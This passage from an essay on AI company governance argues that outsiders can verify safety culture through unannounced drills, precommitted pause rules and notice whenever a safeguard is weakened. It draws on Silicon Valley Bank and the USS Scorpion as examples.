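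They apply this to appointing an official critic. In group experiments, an assigned devil's advocate has little effect if the others know that the dissent is only part of the procedure. A critic without independence or influence may give only the appearance of scrutiny. Information alone is not enough. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department's own stress test showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank. The bank changed the assumptions in its model in response, and it collapsed about two and a half years later.

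Even if nobody can install a culture, outsiders can demand the conditions that give a good one a chance, and evidence of what people do when those conditions matter. According to Kroll and colleagues, one such condition is that the organisation agrees in advance to treat certain concerns as decisive, so that staff do not have to win the argument again each time. OpenAI's new rule on pausing work after the most severe alerts is an example.

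Outsiders can require a company to test such a rule without warning. An evaluator could plant a realistic false alert and time the response. If the company paused its work in ten drills out of ten, that would be good evidence, because a company whose staff obeyed the rule only 70% of the time would have less than a 3% chance of doing so:

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03

The drills would have to happen at busy times as well as quiet ones, including the week before a launch. Staff should not know which alerts are drills, or the results will resemble Ontario's.

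Customers and regulators can also ask for notice whenever a company weakens a safeguard, including who approved the change and why. After the US Navy introduced its SUBSAFE programme for checking that submarine hulls were sound, it lost one more submarine, the USS Scorpion. The navy had cut short the Scorpion's overhaul and left out safety work to return it to service sooner, which an outsider who had seen only the programme's rules would not have known.
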